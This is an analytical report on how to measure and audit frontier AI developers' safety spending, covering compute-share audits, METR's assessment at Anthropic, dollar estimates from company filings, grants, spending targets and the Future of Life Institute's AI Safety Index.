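If all the non-capabilities R&D is safety research, it makes up 5.9% of R&D compute (4 ÷ 68), almost the same as Anthropic's figure, and 4% of all compute. Adding the safeguard classifiers, which count as broad safety work, raises the share of all compute to 8%, or 8.6% if the total excludes idle chips. A company could truthfully publish any of these four numbers as its safety share, so readers need the whole table.

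Non-capabilities R&D might also include work that has nothing to do with safety, such as tests of a new app design. If a quarter of it were product work, safety's share of R&D compute would fall from 5.9% to 4.4%.

Dean and Larsen's second example shows the same company after a deliberate slowdown. Capabilities R&D falls from 64% to 19% of all compute, and non-capabilities R&D rises from 4% to 11%. Safety's share of R&D compute rises from 5.9% to 37%, although its share of all compute less than triples. If the company had cut capabilities R&D by the same amount and left safety research unchanged, safety's share of R&D compute would still have risen to 17%. Anyone tracking this share over time should therefore also track the amount of safety compute.

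#### Publishing and auditing

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a new breakdown every two weeks, which would largely solve the problem of relying on a single week. Each report would explain the method, give the conversion rates between chips, and discuss likely mistakes and discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. They want companies to publish the reports somewhere that misreporting carries a penalty.

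Each report would also describe a random sample of non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 10% of the compute reported as non-capabilities really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one capabilities project. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the project from its description.

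An outside auditor would verify the report. According to Lifland, the auditor has to check that the company splits its visible compute as it claims, and that it isn't using other compute the auditor can't see. Even a perfect record of one group of data centres is not enough if the company does research elsewhere.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method is not strong enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to get around it. Executives might lie, or staff might mislead both the executives and the auditor. A company could also improve its reported numbers without lying outright, for example by having research done on compute outside its records or by classifying capabilities projects generously. Customer privacy is another obstacle, since some customers have contracts under which the company doesn't keep their conversations, so an auditor couldn't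 read them.

Lifland considers publication desirable but less essential than verification. A regulator could enforce a limit with a confidential audit, but outsiders who want to compare companies would learn little from one.

#### When the error is as large as the share

Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional safeguards, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead them. How much this error would affect a safety share of about 6% depends on what the error is a percentage of and which mistakes cause it. The table applies several possibilities to their first example, in which the reported safety share is 5.9% of R&D compute.

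| Type of error | True safety share of R&D compute |
|---|---|
| Safety compute is up to 6% higher or lower than reported | 5.5% to 6.2% |
| The company hides capabilities research equal to 6% of its reported compute | 5.4% |
| Safety research equal to 6% of all compute is listed under capabilities | 14.7% |
| All the reported safety research is really capabilities research | 0% |

The last case is possible with an error of 6% of all compute, because the company reported only 4% as safety research.

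Hidden capabilities research changes the safety share surprisingly little because it only adds to total compute. Misclassifying research as safety or capabilities distorts the share far more. Safety compute is so much smaller than capabilities compute that reclassifying an amount that hardly changes the capabilities figure can reduce the safety figure to zero.

An error of 6% of all compute would be tolerable for Dean and Larsen's purpose. If a company reported that 20% of its compute went to capabilities, the true figure might be 26%, still far below the 66% in their first example, which includes customer use that feeds into training. But the same audit might not be able to tell a company that devotes 6% of its R&D compute to safety from one that devotes none.

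Auditors could reduce this problem by concentrating on the work the company calls safety research. It is only 4% of all compute in the example, so they could examine every sizeable project in it instead of a sample. That would catch capabilities research labelled as safety. Finding safety research listed under capabilities would take longer, but the company would have an incentive to point it out.

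### What METR saw inside Anthropic

A recent assessment of Anthropic shows how much access an outside evaluator can get, and how little of the evidence may reach the public. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It did not set out to measure safety spending.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

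According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try unreleased models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

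Readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators say that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic told them the redactions covered confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

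The redactions also leave compute's role in the speed-up open to dispute. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its R&D compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and that accounting for this expansion reduces AI's contribution to less than half. Figures for the growth of Anthropic's R&D compute would help settle the question. They would also show how much safety compute grew if its share stayed constant, since 6% of a doubled total is twice as much compute.

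METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also compared public and private versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. An outsider with only the public report could not have spotted this difference. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative for the public.

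Evaluators with similar access could check the 6%, though they would need the chip records and the rules Anthropic used to classify its projects. Much of that material might be too sensitive to publish, but a verified percentage, with its definition and margin of error, would help competitors very little. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor the measurements it published in September, including the compute split. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators.

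## Estimating safety spending in money

Developers' spending on safety research goes mainly to salaries and chip time. An outsider who has estimates of safety's share of staff and compute can convert them into dollars if the developer's pay and computing bills are known. Three developers have published these figures in the documents required for a stock-market listing: Z.ai and its Chinese competitor MiniMax for their listings in January 2026, and Anthropic in the prospectus it filed that October.

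### What the accounts contain

*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists the main costs for the first half of 2026 from Anthropic's October prospectus. The last line is the total minus the other costs listed.

| Cost | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 53% |
| Personnel | $3.15 billion | 19% |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17 billion | 19% |
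| Everything else | About $1.7 billion | 10% |
| Total operating expenses | About $17.0 billion | 100% |

None of these lines shows safety spending separately, or even research spending as a whole. The $3.15 billion includes safety researchers' salaries, and the $8.95 billion includes the cost of their experiments.

Anthropic splits its computing bill by use. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the bill went to research and development (R&D) and, by the company's estimate, less than a third went to serving customers. That split makes a dollar estimate possible because Anthropic's 6% safety figure is a share of R&D compute.

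Two much larger numbers in the filing are useless for estimating safety spending. About $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments, mostly because the company had become more valuable. Anthropic has also signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with some payments running to 2045, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Counting 6% of that total as safety spending would give $54 billion, most of it for chips not yet in use.

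Anthropic's prospectus has no line for safety spending, but that is not evidence that the company spends little on safety. Companies write prospectuses for investors, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from a close reading that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

The Chinese filings allow a similar breakdown. Epoch AI took figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from their listing documents and compiled figures for Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports.

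| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4,100 million (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for customers | $2,700 million (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2,900 million (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | Included under staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
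| Total | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |

Safety has no category here either. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic column somewhat speculative, but the prospectus has since supported it. The column implies that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. Anthropic actually spent $4.38 billion in the first nine months, according to Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*. That leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is plausible after about $2.05 billion in the third.

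The best numbers for OpenAI are leaked figures from its audited 2025 statement. The writer Ed Zitron reported them, the Financial Times verified them, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

Alphabet's accounts are the least informative because they cover so much besides AI models. Its annual report for 2024 lists R&D expenses of $49.3 billion and about 183,000 employees, and both figures include people who work on Search, YouTube and self-driving cars. Taking 6% of the R&D figure would give about $3 billion, but that percentage isn't based on any measurement at Alphabet.

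DeepMind's British company has filed its own accounts, but its income came from other parts of Alphabet. The company went from a loss of £477 million in 2019 to a profit of £44 million in 2020, as that income roughly tripled to £826 million. The accounts are a better guide to what Alphabet chose to pay its subsidiary than to what any type of research cost. They also leave out work that Google DeepMind's staff do for other Alphabet companies, such as those in the United States.

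### Adding up staff and compute

A bottom-up estimate starts with the two main costs of safety research:

safety spending ≈ safety staff × cost per person + safety share of R&D compute × cost of R&D compute

Suppose a developer employs 200 safety staff at $1 million each per year and spends $10 billion a year on R&D compute, 6% of it for safety. It then spends $0.2 billion a year on safety staff and $0.6 billion on safety compute, so compute is three-quarters of the $0.8 billion total.

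The estimate is therefore much more sensitive to the compute share than to the headcount. If the true compute share is 4% instead of 6%, the error is $0.2 billion, as much as the pay of all 200 people. Outsiders can improve the estimate more by researching the compute share than by refining the headcount.

Both halves of the estimate must also use the same definition of safety. Kolter's figure of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI is a broad count, while Anthropic's 6% is narrow enough to exclude the classifiers that screen for misuse. Combining numbers like these would produce a total that fits neither definition.

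#### Anthropic's third quarter

The best period for estimating Anthropic's spending is July to September 2026, because the company measured its 6% figure during a week in July. An amended prospectus in November added the quarter's results. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion, and Sacra gives $9.86 billion for compute and infrastructure.

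The R&D share of that bill has to be estimated from the split for the first half of the year. "Most" means R&D took at least 50%. If just under a third went to customers and the rest went to R&D, R&D's share would be about 67%. The high case is Gan's figure for one developer, at least 73% for uses other than paying customers.

Outsiders also have to guess the cost per person. Anthropic's first-half personnel bill of $3.15 billion works out to $6.3 billion a year. If the company had 4,000 to 6,000 employees on average (a guess), each cost about $1 million to $1.6 million a year. Safety researchers may cost more than the average employee, since developers compete hard for them.

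| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 40 | 130 | 300 |
| Cost per person, per year | $1 million | $1.3 million | $1.6 million |
| Staff cost for the quarter | $10 million | $42 million | $120 million |
| R&D share of the compute bill | 50% | 67% | 73% |
| Safety share of R&D compute | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Safety compute for the quarter | $296 million | $395 million | $864 million |
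| Total | $0.31 billion | $0.44 billion | $0.98 billion |
| Share of operating expenses | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.6% |

The figure of 40 staff is McAleese's count from 2025, the figure of 130 comes from the rough subtraction based on Olson's total, and the figure of 300 is a guess. The 12% allows for research that serves both safety and capabilities, which Anthropic left out of its 6%.

Anthropic probably spent between $0.3 billion and $1 billion on safety research that quarter, with the lower half of the range more likely under a narrow definition of safety research. This range assumes that one week in July was typical of the quarter. If the safety share for the whole quarter was 3%, the middle estimate falls to $0.24 billion.

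Outsiders can estimate only the staff half of OpenAI's safety spending. At $1 million to $1.6 million each, 200 safety staff would cost $0.2 billion to $0.32 billion a year, or less than 1% of the company's 2025 costs. OpenAI has not published a measurement of how much of its compute goes to safety. If the roughly $17 billion it paid Microsoft had all been for compute, and a fifth of that had gone to safety, as Sam Altman's 2024 wording suggested, safety compute would have cost $3.4 billion, more than ten times as much as the staff. The true figure could be anywhere from a small fraction of that upwards, so any total would be mostly guesswork.

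#### Why the price of compute matters

A developer's safety spending can rise without any change in its safety work, because the price of compute varies. In the third quarter, $5.0 billion of Anthropic's compute came from short-term deals, which the company said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. The safety compute in the middle column cost $395 million at the average price. If short-term compute cost twice as much per unit as long-term compute, the same safety compute would have cost about $295 million at the long-term price and about $590 million at the short-term price.

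All three prices are valid. The average is best for dividing up a bill the company has already paid. The short-term price is more useful for estimating what extra safety research would cost next month, because the extra chips would probably come from the short-term market.

Growth in compute spending has a larger effect over time. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company's compute spending rose about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. At that rate, safety spending would also quadruple every year if its share stayed the same. If 6% of R&D compute went to safety in 2025 as well, which nobody has measured, that compute cost about $0.25 billion that year. At the same share, Anthropic would have spent more than that on safety in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

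The same percentage also means very different amounts of money at different companies. If Z.ai devoted 6% of its R&D compute to safety, that share came to $11 million in the first half of 2025. Anthropic's 6% would have come to about $360 million in the first half of 2026.

Two developers can devote the same shares of staff costs and R&D compute to safety and still spend different shares of their money on it. If Z.ai and MiniMax each gave safety 3% of staff costs and 6% of R&D compute, safety would make up 4.2% of Z.ai's total costs and 3.2% of MiniMax's, because Z.ai spent a larger part of its money on staff and R&D compute.

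#### Pay in shares and lost sales

A dollar estimate of safety spending can easily leave out some costs, such as pay in shares, which uses no cash. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges, was 15% in the third quarter. Working back from that margin gives roughly $1.1 billion of stock-based pay. Counting only cash therefore gives a lower cost per person than using the full personnel bill.

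Revenue that a developer gives up never appears as an expense. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Removing all of them would lose the company more revenue than the middle estimate of its safety research spending for the same months, about $0.9 billion. But some of those customers broke only commercial terms, and the company would save the compute it uses to serve them, so only part of the lost revenue would be a cost of safety.

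### Starting from the total

A top-down estimate multiplies a developer's whole budget by an assumed safety share. If someone assumes that Anthropic spends 5% of its money on safety, its third-quarter total of $17.5 billion gives a safety figure of $0.88 billion. The $0.88 billion isn't evidence that the share is 5%, because it was calculated from that assumption. Real accounts make the total more accurate, but the share is still assumed.

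Choosing the wrong total can cause an even larger error. Adding Anthropic's first-half revenue to its net loss gives an estimated total spend of $97 billion, so a 3% share for safety would be $2.9 billion. Its actual operating expenses were $17 billion, which would put the same share at $0.5 billion.

Totals are better for ruling out claims about safety spending. If Anthropic had spent $5 billion on safety in the third quarter, that would have been 29% of its operating expenses, or the equivalent of about three-quarters of its R&D compute bill in the middle case. The staff and compute figures don't support an estimate anywhere near that high.

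The same check can be applied to a ratio often cited in public debate. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, has said that 2,000 times as much money goes into making AI more powerful as into making it safe, an estimate he credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. At that ratio, Anthropic's roughly $6 billion of R&D compute in the first half of 2026 would include $3 million for safety, enough to pay about five people for six months. Anthropic's own figure of 6% for safety implies a ratio of about 16 to 1.

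The ratio could still be about right for the world under some definitions. McAleese counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research. At $300,000 each (a guess that allows for lower pay at universities and nonprofits), they would cost $180 million a year, and 2,000 times that is $360 billion. Spending on AI reaches that size only if it includes the construction of data centres, many of which serve customers. Adding Anthropic's safety compute to safety spending would lower the ratio sharply. The ratio is therefore not a suitable measure of what developers spend on their own safety research.

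### Grants and gifts

Money that a developer gives to outside researchers also pays for safety work, but it belongs in a separate total because it buys no staff or chips for the developer. Counting it as internal spending would hide the difference between a company with a large safety team and one that mostly funds outside research. Estimators also have to separate pledges from payments, which can come years later.

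The OpenAI Foundation has made by far the largest pledge, committing $25 billion in October 2025 to health and "AI resilience" without dividing the sum between them. AI resilience is broader than safety research. OpenAI compared it to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet and protects hospitals, banks and power grids. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, and added jobs and community programmes to its purposes.

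Actual payments have been much smaller. The foundation made $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.16% of the $25 billion. Most of that money probably did not fund safety research, since in December 2025 the foundation announced $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community nonprofits. The $1 billion pledge runs until about March 2027, so it is too early to say whether the foundation will keep it. Even if it does, safety research might get only a small part. For example, an even four-way split would give AI resilience $250 million, some of which could go to biosecurity or child protection.

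Grants aimed specifically at safety research have been in the millions.

| Donor | Amount | Purpose | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | $10 million | Outside research on controlling superhuman AI | Announced in December 2023 |
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists | More than $10 million | AI Safety Fund for independent researchers | Announced in October 2023 |
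| OpenAI | $7.5 million | The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute | Announced in February 2026 |
| Anthropic | $2.0 billion | Matching employees' donations to charity | Non-cash charge, third quarter of 2026 |

The last row is on a different scale from the rest and could matter more than all of them. Rijo quotes Anthropic's description of the $2.0 billion as "non-cash charges related to our donation matching program", so it is an accounting charge, not money that charities received that quarter. It covers donations of every kind. If 25% of it eventually went to AI safety organisations, they would receive $0.5 billion, slightly more than the middle estimate of Anthropic's spending on its own safety research in the same three months. At 1%, they would receive $20 million. An estimator would need a breakdown by recipient before counting any of it.

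Including the charge in total costs also lowers the safety share. Without it, Anthropic's third-quarter expenses were about $15.5 billion, and the middle estimate of that share rises from 2.5% to 2.8%.

### Proposed spending targets

The best-known target for safety spending is at least one-third of AI R&D budgets. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote that share to safety and ethical use. A group of Chinese and Western scientists had asked developers for the same minimum in October 2023, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in England. The group also wanted governments to fund university and nonprofit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

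On the narrow definition, Anthropic would be far short of this target. A third of its R&D compute in the third quarter would have cost about $2.2 billion, between five and six times the $395 million in the middle estimate. But "safety and ethical use" covers more than the work counted in Anthropic's 6%. It would presumably include work on bias and misuse, and perhaps the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. How far a developer is from the target would probably depend mainly on whether research that also improves the product counts.

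A target for safety's share of R&D budgets also needs a rule for what counts as safety spending and what counts toward the total. A company could get closer to a third without doing anything new by counting its misuse filters as safety spending and leaving customer compute out of the total. If the rule counts grants, a company could also reach the target by paying outside researchers.

A developer can also meet a target set as a share by spending less on everything else. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical slowdown, safety reaches 37% of R&D compute, passing the one-third test, largely because capabilities research shrinks. Bengio and colleagues might welcome that result, but a funder who wanted more safety research would also need to set a minimum in dollars or chip-hours.

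OpenAI's 20% promise covered only compute. Such a target would be easier to audit than a budget share because it doesn't require agreement on salaries, stock-based pay or the price of chips. But it ignores staffing, so a developer could reserve a fifth of its chips for safety and employ too few researchers to use them. In the example with 200 staff and $10 billion of R&D compute, a 6% share gives each researcher $3 million of compute a year, and a one-third share would give each nearly $17 million. To reach a one-third share, the developer would have to hire many more safety researchers, run far larger experiments or reclassify existing projects as safety work, and an auditor would need to know which it had done.

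## What safety scorecards measure

A scorecard combines many kinds of evidence about a company's safety practices into a single grade. The best-known one, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, gives little reason to think that companies with better practices also put more into safety, because nearly all its evidence concerns what companies publish, promise and test. Its grades are therefore a weak substitute for missing figures on staff, compute and spending.

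### How the institute grades companies

The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth since 2024, covers nine companies and 37 indicators. An indicator is one topic on which the Future of Life Institute collects evidence, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. The evidence runs up to 3 June 2026 and comes from public documents, press reports, a survey of the companies and tests of their models.

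The institute sorted the indicators into six domains, and seven experts in AI research and governance gave each company a letter grade in every domain within their expertise. Written standards describe what an A, B, C, D or F means in each domain, but each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them to get each company's score in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

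The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 2026 only |
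| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 2025 only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | | No |

The numerical scores are better for comparisons than the letter grades, because the Future of Life Institute appears to round down. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 points between the editions, but that took it below 2.3, the value of a C+. Its grade is a C on the 2026 scorecard but still a C+ in the text of the same report. The institute's website describes a simpler scale with no pluses or minuses.

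### How little of the grade concerns resources

No indicator covers how much a company spends on safety, or what share of its staff or compute goes to it. The institute avoids some questions of this kind, such as how much companies invest in protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose the answers.

Two indicators concern resources indirectly. "Technical AI Safety Research" covers a company's safety papers, and "Supporting External Safety Research" covers its help for outside researchers. Both belong to the Existential Safety domain, which is about preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The table shows how much each indicator would count if reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally.

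| Domain | Indicators | Weight of each in the overall score | Evidence about resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 2.8% | None directly |
| Current Harms | 9 | 1.9% | None |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 4.2% | Names of safety teams |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 4.2% | Safety papers, help for outside researchers |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 4.2% | The OpenAI Foundation's pledge |
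| Information Sharing | 10 | 1.7% | None |

With equal weights, the two research indicators make up 8.3% of the overall score. A company that went from an F to an A on both would gain 0.33 points, about half the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta.

#### Safety papers

For the indicator on technical research, reviewers received a table of paper counts and a link to the full list. The list includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, such as interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. It leaves out capabilities research, papers on chatbots' factual errors, and the documents companies release with new models.

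| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total | Existential Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 | D |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | D+ |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | F |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | F |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |

These counts have the usual weaknesses of paper counts. In addition, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute then extended it and added xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies, so a change in a company's count after mid-2025 could come from a different person deciding what qualifies. Even so, Anthropic's count nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, which is another reason to doubt Finke's finding that safety was a shrinking part of its research.

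The grades match the paper counts only loosely. OpenAI got a higher grade than Google DeepMind despite having 12 fewer papers, and Meta, with nine papers, got the same F as companies with none. This is partly because the written standards are based on the quality of a company's strategy for controlling advanced AI and don't require a set number of papers. An A, for example, requires quantitative safeguards, and the institute found no company with a public plan that included them.

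According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the other six companies in this domain only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the difference between a D+ and an F in this domain changed their overall scores by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

Ranking the nine companies by papers instead of overall score gives almost the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match). A company that publishes safety papers usually also publishes the policies and test results that reviewers grade in the other domains, so the correlation doesn't show that the Index measures research effort. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's "substantial investment in technical safety research", but the indicator for such research tracks publications rather than spending.

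#### Help for outside researchers

The evidence on outside research covers mentoring, funding and access to models. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship with funding and mentors, and all three leading developers supply mentors to the MATS programme. Anthropic and OpenAI also give researchers grants of free model use, usually worth up to about $1,000 each. At that rate, 500 grants would cost at most about $0.5 million.

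The largest regular sum comes from a Google DeepMind fund that supposedly gives away $5 million to $15 million a year. The institute links to a third-party grants directory for this figure, not to Google DeepMind, so it needs checking. If the figure is right, the fund takes six to eighteen months to give away the $7.5 million that OpenAI committed to the Alignment Project.

The institute lists the release of downloadable models by Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral as a form of deep access for researchers, and it gives DeepSeek similar credit. Researchers benefit from such models, but a company can release one for purely commercial reasons and without a safety budget.

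### The question about safety staff

In its survey, the institute asks each company to name the teams that focus mainly on technical safety research and to give the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers on each. The answers could have settled much of the uncertainty about headcounts. The institute also asks companies to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's safeguards, from longer-term research. Companies should count each person once, under their main team, so the answers would miss safety work done on other teams, as most outside headcounts do.

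Five companies returned the 2026 survey, and only Z.ai gave a number.

| Company | Safety teams | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eight groups and projects, led by the heads of Safety Systems and Alignment | No number |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | No number |
| Google DeepMind | No answer | No number |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team, and an AI security team | No number |
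| Z.ai | Safety Center | 10+ |

The only staff number in the answers, Z.ai's "10+", belongs under broad safety work and is a poor measure of safety research in the narrow sense. The company describes its Safety Center's work as immediate product safety, including classifiers and jailbreak prevention, and the institute found no safety papers from Z.ai.

The other companies may consider their numbers confidential. The institute publishes the responses, tells companies not to include confidential information and lets them skip questions. But Kolter's figure of about 200 for OpenAI was public before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The entry on OpenAI's safety teams that reviewers received contains only names.

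The institute used the same survey for both 2025 editions and changed it only slightly in 2026, so regular answers to the staffing question would show whether each company's safety teams were growing. Even if companies gave numbers, there would be gaps, because xAI answered the Winter 2025 survey but not the next one, and Meta did the reverse.

Staffing did affect some grades in the Safety Frameworks domain. Z.ai and Alibaba have no published safety framework, but the institute reports that reviewers raised their grades a little because they had dedicated safety teams. Alibaba had not answered the survey, and its entry for safety teams was "not applicable", so the reviewers must have relied on other evidence. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which fits the reports that only two or three people worked on safety there, and advised the company to build a substantial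 one.

These judgements distinguish companies with some safety staff from companies with almost none, but not a team of 50 from a team of 200, because the written standards for the domain don't include team size.

### How reliable the grades are

The advantage of expert judgement over counting is that a reviewer can recognise that one careful study is worth more than ten trivial ones, or that a long policy commits a company to nothing. The usual test of such judgements is whether experts working independently agree. Outsiders can't apply that test here, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't publish any measure of how much the reviewers disagreed. An average of 2.0 could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F.

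The reviewers' written comments show some disagreement. On Governance and Accountability, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Publishing the reviewers' grades without their names would show how common such differences are.

With so few reviewers, one person can change the scores considerably. In Winter 2025 the institute required at least three grades for a domain score. If three people grade a domain and a newcomer is one full letter harsher than the person they replace, the domain score drops by 0.33 and the overall score by 0.06. The same change in all six domains would lower the overall score by 0.33, more than most of the changes between the last two editions. A newcomer who is equally harsh on every company would not change the ranking but would make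 the whole industry appear to get worse.

The panel, the companies and the indicators have all changed from one edition to the next. The number of indicators in the first edition comes from the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 34 | 6 |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 |

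The last two editions are the easiest to compare because they share 35 indicators and six reviewers. The 2026 edition added two indicators under Current Harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use.

Even where the indicators stayed the same, reviewers may have graded more strictly. Risk Assessment had the same six indicators in both editions, but six of the eight companies got a lower letter grade in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI went from a B to a C+, and Z.ai from a D+ to an F. Reviewers may have expected more because the models had become more capable, which is at least as likely as all six companies getting worse at assessing risks within seven months.

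Safety frameworks allow a cleaner test, because some companies did not change theirs between editions. Reviewers in both editions read OpenAI's April 2025 framework and xAI's August 2025 framework. OpenAI's grade for the domain stayed at C+, while xAI's fell from D+ to D. xAI's framework had not become weaker, though the fall was only one step and reviewers could reasonably mark an old document down as the risks grow.

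Grades can also go up when a company weakens a promise. Anthropic dropped from its new framework a commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures fell behind, and one reviewer thought this had undermined frameworks across the industry. Anthropic's grade for the domain still rose, from C+ to B-. Meta replaced a rule to stop development at its highest risk level with one that allows development with safeguards, and its grade rose from D+ to C-. Both companies had published more detailed frameworks than before, and the reviewers evidently gave the added detail more weight than the weaker promises.

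The ranking is more robust than the trends. Removing Existential Safety from the 2026 average would raise Anthropic's score to about 2.9 but leave the order of the companies unchanged, except that Z.ai and Alibaba are too close to separate. Removing Information Sharing has the same effect on the order. The leading companies score higher in nearly every domain, so first place doesn't depend on any single one.

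That consistency does not prove the reviewers are right. They know which company they are grading, so its reputation could influence its marks in every domain. A company that publishes a lot also gives reviewers more to credit in each one.

### Why xAI fell from fourth to seventh

xAI's fall was the most dramatic change in rank between the editions, but its fourth place had been close to a tie. In Winter 2025 the five lowest companies were only 0.19 points apart, and xAI led Meta, two places below, by 0.07.

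Much of the fall in xAI's score may have had nothing to do with xAI. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek lost an average of 0.30 points over the same period, and DeepSeek lost slightly more than xAI. If xAI had lost only that average, it would have scored 0.87, level with Alibaba and just behind Z.ai. The other 0.22 points of its loss are a rough estimate of what was particular to xAI, assuming the three Chinese companies are a fair comparison. Each of them may have had its own reasons for losing points.

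Reviewers had serious complaints about xAI's conduct, including reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of minors. But xAI's score for Current Harms was already 0.57 in Winter 2025, so even a zero in 2026 would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.1.

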